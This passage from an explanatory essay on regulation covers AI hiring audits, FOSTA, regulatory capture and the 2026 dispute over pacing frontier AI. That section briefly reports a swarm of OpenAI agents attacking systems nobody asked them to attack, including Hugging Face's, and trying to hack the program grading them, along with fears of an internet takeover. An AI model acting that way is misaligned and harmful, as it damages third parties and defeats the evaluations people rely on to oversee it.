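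Employers with bad audit results have good reason not to post them. The maximum fine is $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a posted audit with low ratios could help someone win a much larger discrimination case. For example, if posting such an audit raised an employer's chance of losing $10 million in court by five percentage points, the expected cost would be $500,000. Not posting it would have an expected cost of $5,475 if the employer had a 1% chance of paying the maximum annual fine.

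Wright and colleagues found signs that employers think this way. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8, and several of the auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

A larger study complicates this. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to November 2024, which came to 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. Part of the difference is in the counting. If ten audits contain 20 ratios each, and five of them have one low ratio, then half the audits have a problem but only 2.5% of the ratios do. Still, many employers evidently did publish unflattering results, so selective posting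 is at most part of the explanation for how few audits there are. (Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though not all such software falls under the law.)

Some of the audits look like symbolic compliance. The law lets auditors use artificial test data when there is too little real data, and they did so in 16% of the reports. In at least one case, the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores put about half of every group above the median, so every ratio will be close to 1 no matter how biased the tool is.

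Audits of real applicants had gaps too, since 83% of all the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but another 50 applicants did not give their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, it advanced 45 of 150 women, or 30%, and the true ratio is 0.6. When Gerchick and colleagues made this worst-case assumption about each group in turn, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants resemble the others, the figure was 28%.

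The city did little to find violations. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the agency's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". The agency relied mainly on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer. The agency had also reviewed 32 companies with published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

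Those 17 are the best evidence of under-compliance, because they concern companies that had published audits, and most of those companies presumably accepted that the law applied to them. They also show that the incentives had become perverse, since the city reviewed only companies that had posted something. An employer that posted nothing avoided both the review and the lawsuits.

The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to investigate all of the potential violations. (Timko and Schmidt, who describe this reply, work for a firm that sells these audits, so stricter enforcement would be good for their business.)

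Nobody knows whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. The public doesn't know which employers use the tools, and the posted audits are not a fair sample. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) now requires a study of how these and other algorithmic tools affect employees.

### Excessive caution and FOSTA

Where penalties are heavy, firms may do far more than a law requires. A website that hosts other people's advertisements bears the full cost of a lawsuit but gets only a small part of the advertisements' value. Suppose its personals section earns $100,000 a year and brings a 1% yearly chance of a $50 million judgment. The expected loss is $500,000 a year, so the owner will close the section even if 999 of every 1,000 advertisements are lawful and matter a great deal to the people who posted them. When firms withdraw lawful services, they are probably being too cautious,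 especially if no court has yet said what the law forbids.

The usual example is the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act (FOSTA), an American law passed in 2018. Its stated aim was to let prosecutors and victims act against websites that knowingly help sex traffickers. The main target was Backpage, a classified-advertising site where traffickers had advertised children. In 2016 a federal appeals court had held that Section 230 protected Backpage from a lawsuit by some of the victims. FOSTA removed that protection for certain claims. It also made it a crime to run a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution, punishable by up to 10 years in prison, or 25 in aggravated cases. Congress added that Section 230 was "never intended to provide legal protection" to such websites, though a different Congress had passed that section in 1996.

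Platforms reacted before the bill became law. Within two days of the Senate's vote in March 2018, Craigslist closed its American personals section, including the listings for friendship and relationships. It said it could not take the risk without jeopardising its other services. Reddit banned several forums about sex work. Pounced.org, a small dating site for fans of cartoon animals, shut down. None of these sites was Backpage, and most of what they removed had nothing to do with trafficking.

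Sex workers say the closures also made their work more dangerous, because they had used some of these websites to screen clients and warn each other about violent ones. In a 2020 survey by Hacking//Hustling, a group that campaigns for sex workers, about a third of roughly 100 online respondents reported more violence from clients since the law. The sample was small and self-selected, so we can't infer from it how common this experience was.

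Prosecutors, meanwhile, rarely charged anyone with the new crime. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in June 2021 that the Justice Department had brought one case under it in three years. No victim had yet won damages under the law's new civil provision. Prosecutors told the office that the law was new and that they had succeeded with older laws, such as those against racketeering and money laundering. Between 2014 and 2020 they brought at least 11 criminal cases against people who ran websites in the commercial sex market.

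A law that frightened every guilty website into closing would need few prosecutions, so a single prosecution doesn't prove that FOSTA failed. But the Government Accountability Office also found that much of the market had moved to websites hosted abroad, which made it harder for police to gather evidence. It is unclear how much of this move FOSTA caused. Federal agents had already seized Backpage, the biggest website in the market and FOSTA's main target, under older laws on April 6, 2018, five days before the president signed the bill. Losing Backpage would have scattered its users even without FOSTA.

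The libertarian magazine Reason writes that FOSTA "strangled aspects of online speech and commerce". Craigslist's personals are a clear example of lost speech, though nobody has measured the total. The loss was foreseeable, since the court in *Zeran* had warned in 1997 that services facing liability would delete too much. In 2023 an appeals court read FOSTA narrowly, as covering roughly the kind of help that makes someone an accomplice to a crime. Craigslist might have been safe under that reading, but it had closed its personals five years earlier.

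### Fixed costs and size thresholds

A rule can have unwanted effects even if every firm complies in good faith, because many compliance costs don't depend on a firm's size. Suppose the lawyers, record-keeping and audit for a new rule cost each firm $1 million a year. If firms normally make a profit of 10% of revenue, the rule takes all the profit of a firm with $10 million in revenue, but only a thousandth of the profit of a firm with $10 billion.

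Other costs grow with the firm. A platform with more advertisements needs more people to review them, and regulators may watch it more closely. If the rule also costs every firm 1% of its revenue, the small firm pays 11% and the large one 1.01%, so the burden is about 11 times as heavy for the small firm rather than 1,000 times. Evaluators therefore need to know how much of a rule's cost is fixed before deciding that it favours large firms. After the deadline, they can check whether small firms have closed or been sold and whether the largest have gained market share, as the largest website vendors did for a while under the GDPR.

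At a hearing on April 11, 2018, Congressman Fred Upton asked Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook (now Meta), whether complicated rules might protect companies like his from new competitors. Zuckerberg replied that regulation often creates rules that a company with Facebook's resources "can easily comply with" but that may be harder for a startup (U.S. House of Representatives, preliminary transcript, 2018). The day before, he had agreed with a senator that regulation must not "cement in" the companies that are already winning (Office of Senator Dan Sullivan, *Senator Sullivan*, 2018). People often quote this as a confession, but he was also arguing for regulating Facebook cautiously, which was in the company's interest. His claim is still credible because the arithmetic supports it.

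Legislators often respond by exempting small firms, as the scam-advertisement law does for platforms with up to a million users. This solves the problem for firms well below the threshold but gives firms just below it a reason not to grow. Suppose the $1 million rule applies only to firms with revenue of at least $10 million, and a firm with revenue of $9.9 million keeps 20 cents of each extra dollar as profit. Growing to $10.5 million would add $120,000 to its profit, but complying would cost $1 million. The firm would earn more by staying below the threshold unless it could reach about $14.9 million.

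There is good evidence that firms behave like this. In France, many labour rules used to apply once a firm had 50 employees, and the economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found an unusually large number of firms with 49. A cluster just below a threshold is a sign that firms are avoiding the rule, although some of the French firms may have stayed small only on paper, for example by splitting in two. A threshold can also move the harm, because scammers will advertise on small platforms if they find that those platforms don't have to remove their advertisements.

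Legislators can soften the threshold by phasing the obligations in. If the cost rose steadily from nothing at $10 million of revenue to the full $1 million at $20 million, the firm that grew to $10.5 million would pay $50,000 and keep most of its extra profit. Phasing in is harder for a duty such as an annual audit, because half an audit may be useless. Phasing in also does little about scammers who move, so a threshold based on risk is probably better than one based on size where small firms can cause as much harm as large ones.

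### What regulators are rewarded for

Officials have incentives of their own. Suppose a drug agency is considering a medicine that would save 1,000 people and kill 100 others through side effects, a net gain of 900 lives. If the agency approves it, the families of the 100 will know what happened and blame the agency, while the 1,000 who would die without the drug would seem to have died of their illness. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore ask for another trial.

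This bias depends on who can see the harm. In the 1980s, people with AIDS knew they were dying while they waited for drugs, and in 1988 they protested outside the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency created a faster route to approval in 1992. Some officials resist the bias even without protests. When the Federal Aviation Administration refused to ban babies from flying on their parents' laps, it took into account road deaths that hardly anyone would have blamed on it.

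Regulators also tend to get credit for activity, partly because it is easier to count than results. An agency that reviews 32 companies can report 32 reviews whether it finds one problem or 17. Experiments by Van Ryzin and colleagues suggest that the public may share this preference for activity.

Nick Caputo, who studies law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, argued that AI could make government agencies better at gathering information, reasoning and explaining their decisions. In *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (2026), the economist James Broughel objects that Caputo considers what agencies could do but not what their officials want. An official who has already made a decision could use AI to write a more convincing justification for it, in which case the agency would produce more documents but no better rules.

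Broughel thinks AI could even make agencies less informed. American agencies must invite public comments on proposed rules, and courts can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a significant comment. A detailed comment used to take a lot of work to write, so it suggested that the sender had something at stake and knew the subject. If anyone can now produce one with little effort, officials may stop taking detailed comments seriously, and people with real expertise may stop sending them. The New York Attorney General found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal to repeal net neutrality were fabricated, and that was before modern AI made plausible comments so easy to write.

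Caputo replies, in a note published with Broughel's essay, that Congress, the courts and the public can use AI too. They could check an agency's reasoning directly, which would give officials an incentive to decide well. He agrees that agencies need the right incentives and that legal reforms are probably necessary.

Local Law 144 gives both Caputo and Broughel some support. The agency said it lacked resources, and AI could help with that, since software could search thousands of employers' websites for audits at little cost. Caputo's point about oversight also fits, because an outside reviewer with no reason to protect the agency found 17 potential violations where the agency had found one, and the agency then accepted most of the reviewer's recommendations. But the recommendations it refused would have required it to look for violations, and software can't make an agency do that if its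 leaders don't want to. Broughel's objection is therefore stronger, unless the overseers can also impose consequences and care about results. A legislature or a public that rewards activity would use AI to count more of it.

Leadership may matter more than either of them allows. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (November 2026) warned companies to expect more aggressive enforcement from the same agency, which had more money, more staff and a new commissioner, Sam Levine, formerly of the Federal Trade Commission.

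## Regulatory capture and what a backer's motive proves

Employers in New York had to work around Local Law 144 as the city wrote it, but firms with more influence can try to shape a law before it passes or win over the agency that enforces it. *Regulatory capture* means steering a law or regulator away from the public's interests and towards those of the regulated industry or another special interest. People often allege capture as soon as a large company supports a rule, because they assume that a rule with a self-interested backer must be bad for everyone else.

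### Stigler's market for regulation

An older view, *public interest theory*, holds that governments regulate to correct market failures. A railway without competitors can overcharge its passengers, a factory can pollute a river it doesn't own, and patients can't tell whether a drug is safe. The theory predicts that governments will regulate where such problems are serious, but it doesn't explain how the public's need for a rule leads legislators to vote for it.

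In his 1971 article "The Theory of Economic Regulation", George Stigler, a colleague of Friedman's at the University of Chicago, offered an explanation that led him to a different prediction. He treated regulation as something politicians supply and industries buy with votes and money. He wrote that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit".

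To see how this could happen in a democracy, suppose five large platforms want a licensing rule that would keep new competitors out of online advertising. Each platform would earn an extra $200 million a year, or $1 billion in total. Advertisers would pass their higher costs on to 100 million shoppers, who would each pay $12 more a year, or $1.2 billion in total. The country as a whole would therefore lose $200 million a year.

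The platforms will probably get their rule anyway. Each of them can spend $10 million on lobbying and still make a large profit, and five companies can easily agree to share the work. A shopper would have to find out about the rule, work out that it raises prices and persuade millions of others to care, just to save $12. She can't do much at the next election either, because she has one vote to cast on dozens of issues. A legislator who backs the rule therefore gains donations and loses almost nothing.

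Stigler also explained why an industry might prefer such a rule to cash. A subsidy attracts new firms, which take a share until little is left for the original ones, whereas a barrier to entry keeps new firms out. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and had not allowed any new major airline to start since the board's creation in 1938.

Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight, while farmers wanted high ones. States where farmers owned more trucks tended to allow heavier trucks, as he expected. But public interest theory could predict the same thing, since those states also had the most to gain from heavy trucks.

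Later events fit the theory poorly. Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, although most of the large ones objected, and later closed the Board. Car makers had also failed to stop the safety rules that Peltzman studied. In 1976 Peltzman extended Stigler's model so that officials weigh the industry's support against voters' anger, which means an industry seldom gets everything it wants. Campaigners and journalists can shift that balance by telling shoppers where their $12 went.

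### Bootleggers and Baptists

Stigler's theory doesn't explain why rules that serve an industry so often have an attractive stated aim. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, suggested an explanation in 1983. Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because legal shops had to close for the day. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the law, and the bootleggers gave them a financial one. Friedman had described the minimum wage in much the same way, with do-gooders in front and trade unions behind them.

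The commercial backers may care more about a rule's details than about its aim. A law that punished people for drinking on Sundays would have suited the Baptists just as well, but it would have hurt the bootleggers. After Congress amended American clean-air law in 1977, new coal-fired power stations had to remove a share of the sulphur from their smoke even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, while producers of high-sulphur coal in the eastern states wanted to stop power companies from switching to cleaner coal from the west. The legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler argued in 1981 that switching would often have cut pollution more cheaply.

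A rule can work well even when a company backs it for commercial reasons. In the 1980s DuPont was the world's largest maker of CFCs, chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. It opposed limits on them for years, then supported an international limit in 1986, when it could expect to profit from selling substitutes. The Montreal Protocol followed in 1987, and the ozone layer has since begun to recover. DuPont was a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, but the treaty is still one of the most successful environmental rules.

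### What it takes to show capture

Some definitions of capture are broader than others. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law article, quotes a broad one from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, which covers every way that special interests influence what the state does. By that definition, patients who persuade a drug agency to speed up its trials have captured it, whether or not anyone is worse off.

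The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss set a stricter standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Someone who alleges capture must first define the public interest in enough detail for others to dispute the definition. They must then show that policy moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, they must show that the industry intended this shift and took action that plausibly caused a good part of it.

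A very large platform might support the scam-advertisement law because its smaller rivals have no reviewers, but that motive alone does not prove capture. Suppose, however, that an early draft let platforms catch scams by any method, while the final version requires every platform to employ 1,000 human reviewers. If software catches scams just as well, and emails show that the large platform's lobbyists wrote the new clause, the evidence for capture is strong.

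An industry can also gain from a rule without having captured the regulator. Carpenter showed in 2004 how this could happen with drug approvals. A drug agency that wants to avoid mistakes will trust companies it already knows, and patients will press it hardest to approve the first treatment for a disease. Both tendencies favour established firms. Someone who looked only at who gained would mistake this for capture, although the agency was trying to protect its reputation and respond to patients.

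Capture also comes in degrees. Suppose the best version of a rule would be worth $500 million to the public and lobbyists have reduced its value to $200 million. Carpenter and Moss call this *weak capture*, because the public is still better off than without the rule. In *strong capture*, the public would be better off with no rule, as in the example of the five platforms. People who allege capture often demand repeal, but that is the right answer only to strong capture, and even then a better rule may be possible.

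The industries Stigler described wanted barriers against competitors, but many firms just want governments to leave them alone. Carpenter uses the term *corrosive capture* for industry influence that weakens rules or their enforcement. In May 2023, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked the US Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI models. A month later, Time magazine reported that OpenAI had lobbied the EU to soften its AI Act, and that some of the changes it wanted had appeared in the text. That meets part of the standard, since OpenAI clearly lobbied and the text changed in ways it wanted. Meeting the rest would take evidence that the changes hurt the public and that European legislators would not have made them anyway. Other companies had lobbied for similar changes.

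Blocked bills are even harder to assess. If a bill dies in committee, there is no statute to compare with an early draft, and most bills die whether or not an industry opposes them.

### Studies of capture in AI policy

*Law Proofing the Future* gives good reasons to expect capture in AI policy: innovation is rapid, resources are concentrated in a few firms, and those firms know far more than their regulators. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that this knowledge gap matters even when nobody is corrupt, because regulators find it hard not to defer to the firms' expertise. An official who has never trained a large model has to ask somebody which tests are practical, and most of the people who know work for the companies she regulates.

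The first detailed study, *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), drew on interviews with 17 AI policy experts. In 15 of the interviews, experts said that industry influenced policy by setting the agenda, meaning that it affected which problems officials think about. Thirteen mentioned advocacy and ten mentioned influence over academic research. Most of the experts worried about corrosive capture, fearing that the United States would end up with no AI regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that emphasised some goals at the expense of others.

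Interviews are a good way to discover how influence might work, especially when it leaves few public records. But interviews with 17 experts can't establish how common each practice is, and the experts may be wrong about what changed an official's mind. The study also describes American policy in 2024, before most of the events people now argue about.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, used news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "hyping technologies" and "playing victim", and looked for them in 100 articles. Colleagues had collected 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from the periods around three international AI summits. The researchers found 249 instances in total, and 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none.

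The list is useful for knowing what to look for, such as the revolving door between government and industry. Birhane and colleagues mention Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who became a shareholder in and adviser to Mistral, a French AI company. The counts are less informative because they depend heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of those from Reuters, presumably because the people in the forum were collecting articles about industry influence while Reuters was reporting the news.

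The labels also involved a lot of judgement. Two researchers read each of the 100 articles separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and had none in common for 35. They settled their differences by discussion, which can correct mistakes but doesn't show that another pair of readers would have reached the same result.

Many of the mechanisms in Birhane and colleagues' study are not capture by Carpenter and Moss's standard. A company that breaks copyright law or exaggerates what its product can do hasn't necessarily changed any rules. Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not show a causal effect on regulation. Their study is therefore good evidence that journalists often report conduct that could lead to capture, but poor evidence of how often that conduct leads to capture.

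### The dispute of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had begun to help build its successors, which had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, and had tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

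His plan had three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators, such as the research group METR, the kind of access employees have, so they could check whether it was keeping its safety commitments. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and without conditions. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government support because some kinds of coordination are "legally challenging". Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

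Altman had already moved in this direction. After the attack he said on a podcast that companies might have to "pace the rate of AI development", according to a July report, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026). On September 12 he pledged that OpenAI would give evaluators the same access, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

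David Sacks, who had been the White House's AI adviser until March and still chaired the president's council on science and technology, responded almost at once. According to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, he told the two companies that they could avoid building superintelligence simply by agreeing not to. He also told them to stop pretending that the government had to suspend antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", and to stop asking for an approval process that would replace product liability. If they insisted on their own regulatory framework, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

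The conservative commentator Erick Erickson argues Sacks's side more fully in *Against AI regulatory capture* (The Alpena News, 2026). He points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that large companies can afford the fixed cost of audits more easily than startups can. He also notes that some of Anthropic's early investors fund groups that campaign for AI safety, and he expects the new regulator to take its advice from those groups and its evaluators from METR.

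His best point concerns Meta, whose freely available models he puts about four months behind the leaders. If every company halved its speed, Meta would need eight months to reach the leaders' present level, so their lead would double. If only the leaders halved their speed, Meta would catch up with them in eight months. A joint slowdown is therefore worth a lot to the leaders. Amodei more or less says so himself when he writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

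The same arithmetic is also Amodei's best defence. If Anthropic slowed down alone, its competitors would overtake it, and the most capable models would arrive almost as soon anyway. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Suppose two companies each earn $10 billion if both race and $12 billion if both slow down, while a company that races alone earns $15 billion and leaves the other with $5 billion. Each earns more by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would earn more if both slowed down. Sacks's advice to go ahead and slow down doesn't solve this unless the companies are allowed to make a binding agreement.

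These could equally be the profits of two airlines deciding whether to cut their fares. Two airlines that agree to keep fares high also escape a prisoner's dilemma, and antitrust law is meant to prevent such agreements. The AI companies' wish for an agreement therefore fits both Amodei's account and Sacks's. But while high fares hurt passengers, slower AI could help or hurt the public, depending on how likely it is to prevent a disaster.

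Amodei's worry about antitrust law had a basis. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division had said he wanted to make sure that AI companies "aren't running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration". It doesn't follow that the companies need an exemption. In the passage Erickson quotes, Amodei says it would be helpful for the government to "mediate or at least enable" the discussions, which is less than suspending antitrust law. If officials ran the meetings and published what the companies agreed, the companies would find it harder to discuss prices or divide up customers.

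Amodei can also point out that much of the industry has been pushing against regulation. Birhane and colleagues describe a political fund, whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman, that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies". Sacks is himself a venture capitalist. If a possible profit from a policy discredits a person's argument for it, we would have to dismiss Sacks's argument as well as Amodei's, along with those of nearly everyone who knows much about the subject.

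Other critics share Sacks's suspicion of Anthropic but draw the opposite conclusion from it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that the company winning the race should not design the rules. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a summary of that piece, he adds that Amodei's comparison of evaluators with bank supervisors fails because the supervisors have serious government penalties behind them. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, also wants regulation but would not leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse", but still propose a way to hold the safety talks. Sacks and Karpf have similar views of Amodei's commercial interests, yet Sacks wants less regulation than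 Amodei does and Karpf wants more, so those interests can't settle which of them is right.

### Testing the charge of capture

Carpenter and Moss's standard starts with a definition of the public interest. Amodei and Sacks could both accept that a rule serves the public if it can be expected to prevent more harm than it causes by making AI products arrive later or cost more. They would disagree about the numbers. Amodei thinks a disaster is likely enough to justify delay, while Sacks thinks liability and pressure from customers already make the companies careful.

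The charge of capture is weakest on the next requirement, a shift in policy away from the public interest. When Sacks made the charge, no rule existed that anyone could have captured. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, still offered only "an early outline" of possible legislation. The legislation would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators, limit how far AI can speed up its own development, and pace progress at the frontier. The closest thing to a change in policy was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocated steps similar to his evaluator plan across the industry. Nobody has shown that the Accord made the public worse off.

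The last requirement is that the industry caused the shift. If Congress passed Amodei's five principles, his essays would be one plausible cause, but so would the attack by OpenAI's agents and a July statement in which employees of several competing companies asked Washington to help develop ways to pace AI. According to Fortune (2026), the head of a watchdog group found it striking that people from such bitter rivals agreed. Their agreement offers some reassurance that the concern is well founded, because engineers who think a technology is dangerous probably know something about it. It is less reassuring about competition, since rivals also have strong reason to form a cartel.

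Sacks's allegation is therefore a so far unproven prediction. His proposed test doesn't help confirm it. He says that insisting on a regulatory framework would show that the companies were seeking capture, but a company that sincerely believed in the danger, and would fall behind its competitors if it slowed down alone, would insist on one too. The investors' donations are ambiguous for the same reason. Someone who feared AI might well fund both a company that promised to be careful and a group that campaigned for safety.

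A better way to test sincerity, which Sargeant proposed for double effect, is to ask whether the backer would gladly switch to a version of the policy that did the same good without the suspicious benefit. Congress could charge companies for evaluators in proportion to their revenue, have a public body choose the evaluators, and exempt small developers whose models pose little risk. If Anthropic supported these changes, Sacks's explanation would look less likely. If it opposed them while still praising the aim, he would have much better evidence than he has now.

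Even proof of a selfish motive would not show that a rule is harmful, as DuPont's support for the CFC limits illustrates, and sincere people can back a rule that does nothing or makes things worse. A backer's interests are still some evidence about a rule. Suppose that 50 of 100 proposed rules would help the public and 50 would hurt it, and that the leading companies support 15 of the helpful rules and 30 of the harmful ones, because harmful rules more often keep out competitors. Then only a third of the rules they support are helpful, compared with half of all the rules. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone who knows nothing else about a rule should be more suspicious of it when the market leader endorses it. Reading the rule provides much better evidence.

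A backer's motives are most useful for deciding which parts of a rule to read closely. A market leader has little reason to distort a rule's general aim, but it has strong reason to care who must comply and who picks the auditors. Erickson warns that if Congress creates an approval process "keyed to model size", Anthropic will clear the threshold and startups will not. But if small models were exempt, the threshold would spare most startups and put the burden on Anthropic. It would protect Anthropic only if startups that wanted to build large models couldn't afford the approval process, or if Congress set the threshold low enough to cover small models too. Legislators can check a draft for both problems without knowing Amodei's motives.

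Motives also affect how far to trust what a company says about itself. Anthropic has an interest in saying that its safety practices are good, so outsiders need to check them. The evaluators' own interests matter too. Sacks says the evaluator METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". If so, METR's praise for Anthropic should carry less weight than its criticism. METR's findings could still be right, and a second evaluator without those ties could check them by repeating the most important tests.

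Finally, a company's interests help predict whether it will keep a voluntary promise once keeping it becomes a burden. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), safety researchers said that the programme fell far short of what the company had promised. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements because nobody had forced OpenAI to make them, but concluded that they did not provide the access Altman had pledged in September. OpenAI may have had good reasons to limit access, such as protecting its secrets, and it called the agreements a first phase. Still, Karpf's point about bank supervisors looks stronger than it did in September, since no regulator can penalise OpenAI for giving its evaluators less access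 than Altman promised.

If Congress passes no law, the companies and investors that campaigned against one will be accused of capture for blocking it. The fund's tens of millions of dollars would show that they had tried to influence Congress, just as Amodei's essays show that he had. To establish corrosive capture, a critic would still have to show that a particular bill would have served the public, had enough support to pass, and lost that support because of what the industry did. The critic could start with lobbying records and successive drafts of the bill.

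## How people judge the motives of governments and companies

Sacks treated Anthropic's commercial interests as a reason to reject its proposals. The economist Arnold Kling says in *Timothy Taylor on Economics and Morality* that many people reason like this about far more than AI. He calls the habit the *intention heuristic*. People conclude that an act is good if its motive is selfless, and that it is not if its motive is self-interested. Kling thinks this explains why people admire non-profit organisations and distrust economics, which teaches that selfish people often do useful things.

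Kling offers this as a hypothesis and cites no experiments for it. In its strict form, it predicts that people will approve of a well-meant failure and disapprove of a selfish success. Experiments mostly support a weaker version, that motives still affect people's judgement once they know the results.

### Motives against results

The most direct test comes from *Laypeople have difficulty processing efficiency when assessing environmental policies* (Marie, Trad and Strickland, 2025), which reports six studies with 2,759 French participants. In one study, 247 people read two stories about the chief executive of a cement company. In one story, he cares deeply about climate change and adopts a policy that cuts the company's emissions by 10% and loses it €100 million. In the other, he says he cares only about profit, and his policy cuts emissions by 80% and earns €100 million. People rated how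 commendable each decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. The selfish decision scored about one standard deviation lower, although it did far more for the climate.

The gap was nearly as large (0.82) when a chief executive promoted gender equality. It was much smaller when a minister regulated immigration (0.23), and it was small enough to be due to chance when a minister promoted France's authority abroad.

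These ratings are weaker evidence for Kling's view than they seem, because "commendable" is a word for praising people. The altruist gave up €100 million for his principles, while the selfish man would have been foolish to refuse. Someone could admire the altruist more for this and still prefer the selfish man's policy.

Marie and colleagues saw this problem, and in a later experiment they asked 1,105 people how far they supported the policy. Each person read only one version of the story. The policy either cut French industry's emissions by 2% and cost €13 billion, or cut them by 80% and saved €13 billion. The person behind it was a chief executive or a minister, whose motive was altruistic, selfish or unstated. (The selfish motive was now to improve the image of the company or the party, since nobody would adopt a policy that loses €13 billion to make money.)

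Results now counted for more than motives. Support for the effective policy was about 1.04 standard deviations higher than for the ineffective one. Compared with giving no motive, a selfish motive lowered support by 0.45 standard deviations and an altruistic one raised it by 0.11, so the difference between the two motives was about half as large as the effect of results. With a minister in charge, the effective policy with a selfish motive averaged 5.04 out of 7, and the ineffective policy with an altruistic motive averaged 4.06. With a chief executive in charge, the averages were 5.65 and 5.08.

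That counts against the strict form of the heuristic. People supported policies from leaders who openly said they didn't care about climate change, although the researchers had predicted that people would prefer the altruistic failures. Marie and colleagues still think people responded too little to results. When participants were given no motive, a policy that cut emissions 40 times as much scored only about 1.5 points higher, but a seven-point scale can't show a 40-fold difference. Their better evidence is that an altruistic minister could spend €13 billion on a 2% cut and still score 4, the middle of the scale.

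One reason may be that few people know whether €13 billion is a lot for a government to spend. In the last experiment, 800 people read that this was the state's entire annual budget for sustainable development, "which is colossal". The text also described each policy as efficient or inefficient for its cost. Support for the minister's selfishly motivated but successful policy was now 1.11 standard deviations higher than for the altruistic but failed one, about twice the gap for ministers in the earlier experiment. Most of the change came from lower support for the failed policy. Showing the two policies side by side made no detectable difference.

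Telling people that a policy is inefficient almost tells them how to rate it, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that description from the effect of the comparison with the budget. Testing the comparison alone would be useful, because an official could add one to a report on any law without prejudging the law.

### Voters and good intentions

Voters seem to care even more about intentions. In *The Road to Reelection Is Paved with Good Intentions*, Andrews and Bokemper (2025) ran online games in which people played politicians or voters for real money. The politician chose between a policy that was meant to help voters and one that was not, but did not fully control the result. The voter then decided whether to re-elect the politician or replace them with a computer. Gaskell's *Do Intentions Matter in Politics?* reports that more than 3,000 people took part. In one experiment,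 where the policy did not affect the voters' own payments, a good outcome raised support for the politician by 12.4 percentage points, while good intentions raised it by nearly 50.

A voter who cared only about future results would behave much the same, so this is not clear evidence for the intention heuristic. To her, a bad result counts against a politician only while she doesn't know which policy he chose, just as a disaster is no longer evidence of carelessness once the files prove that the regulator was careful. If she learns that he chose the helpful policy, she should want to keep him, because he will probably choose it again. On this reading, the 12.4 points are harder to justify than the 50, and may be a case of the outcome bias that Baron and Hershey found.

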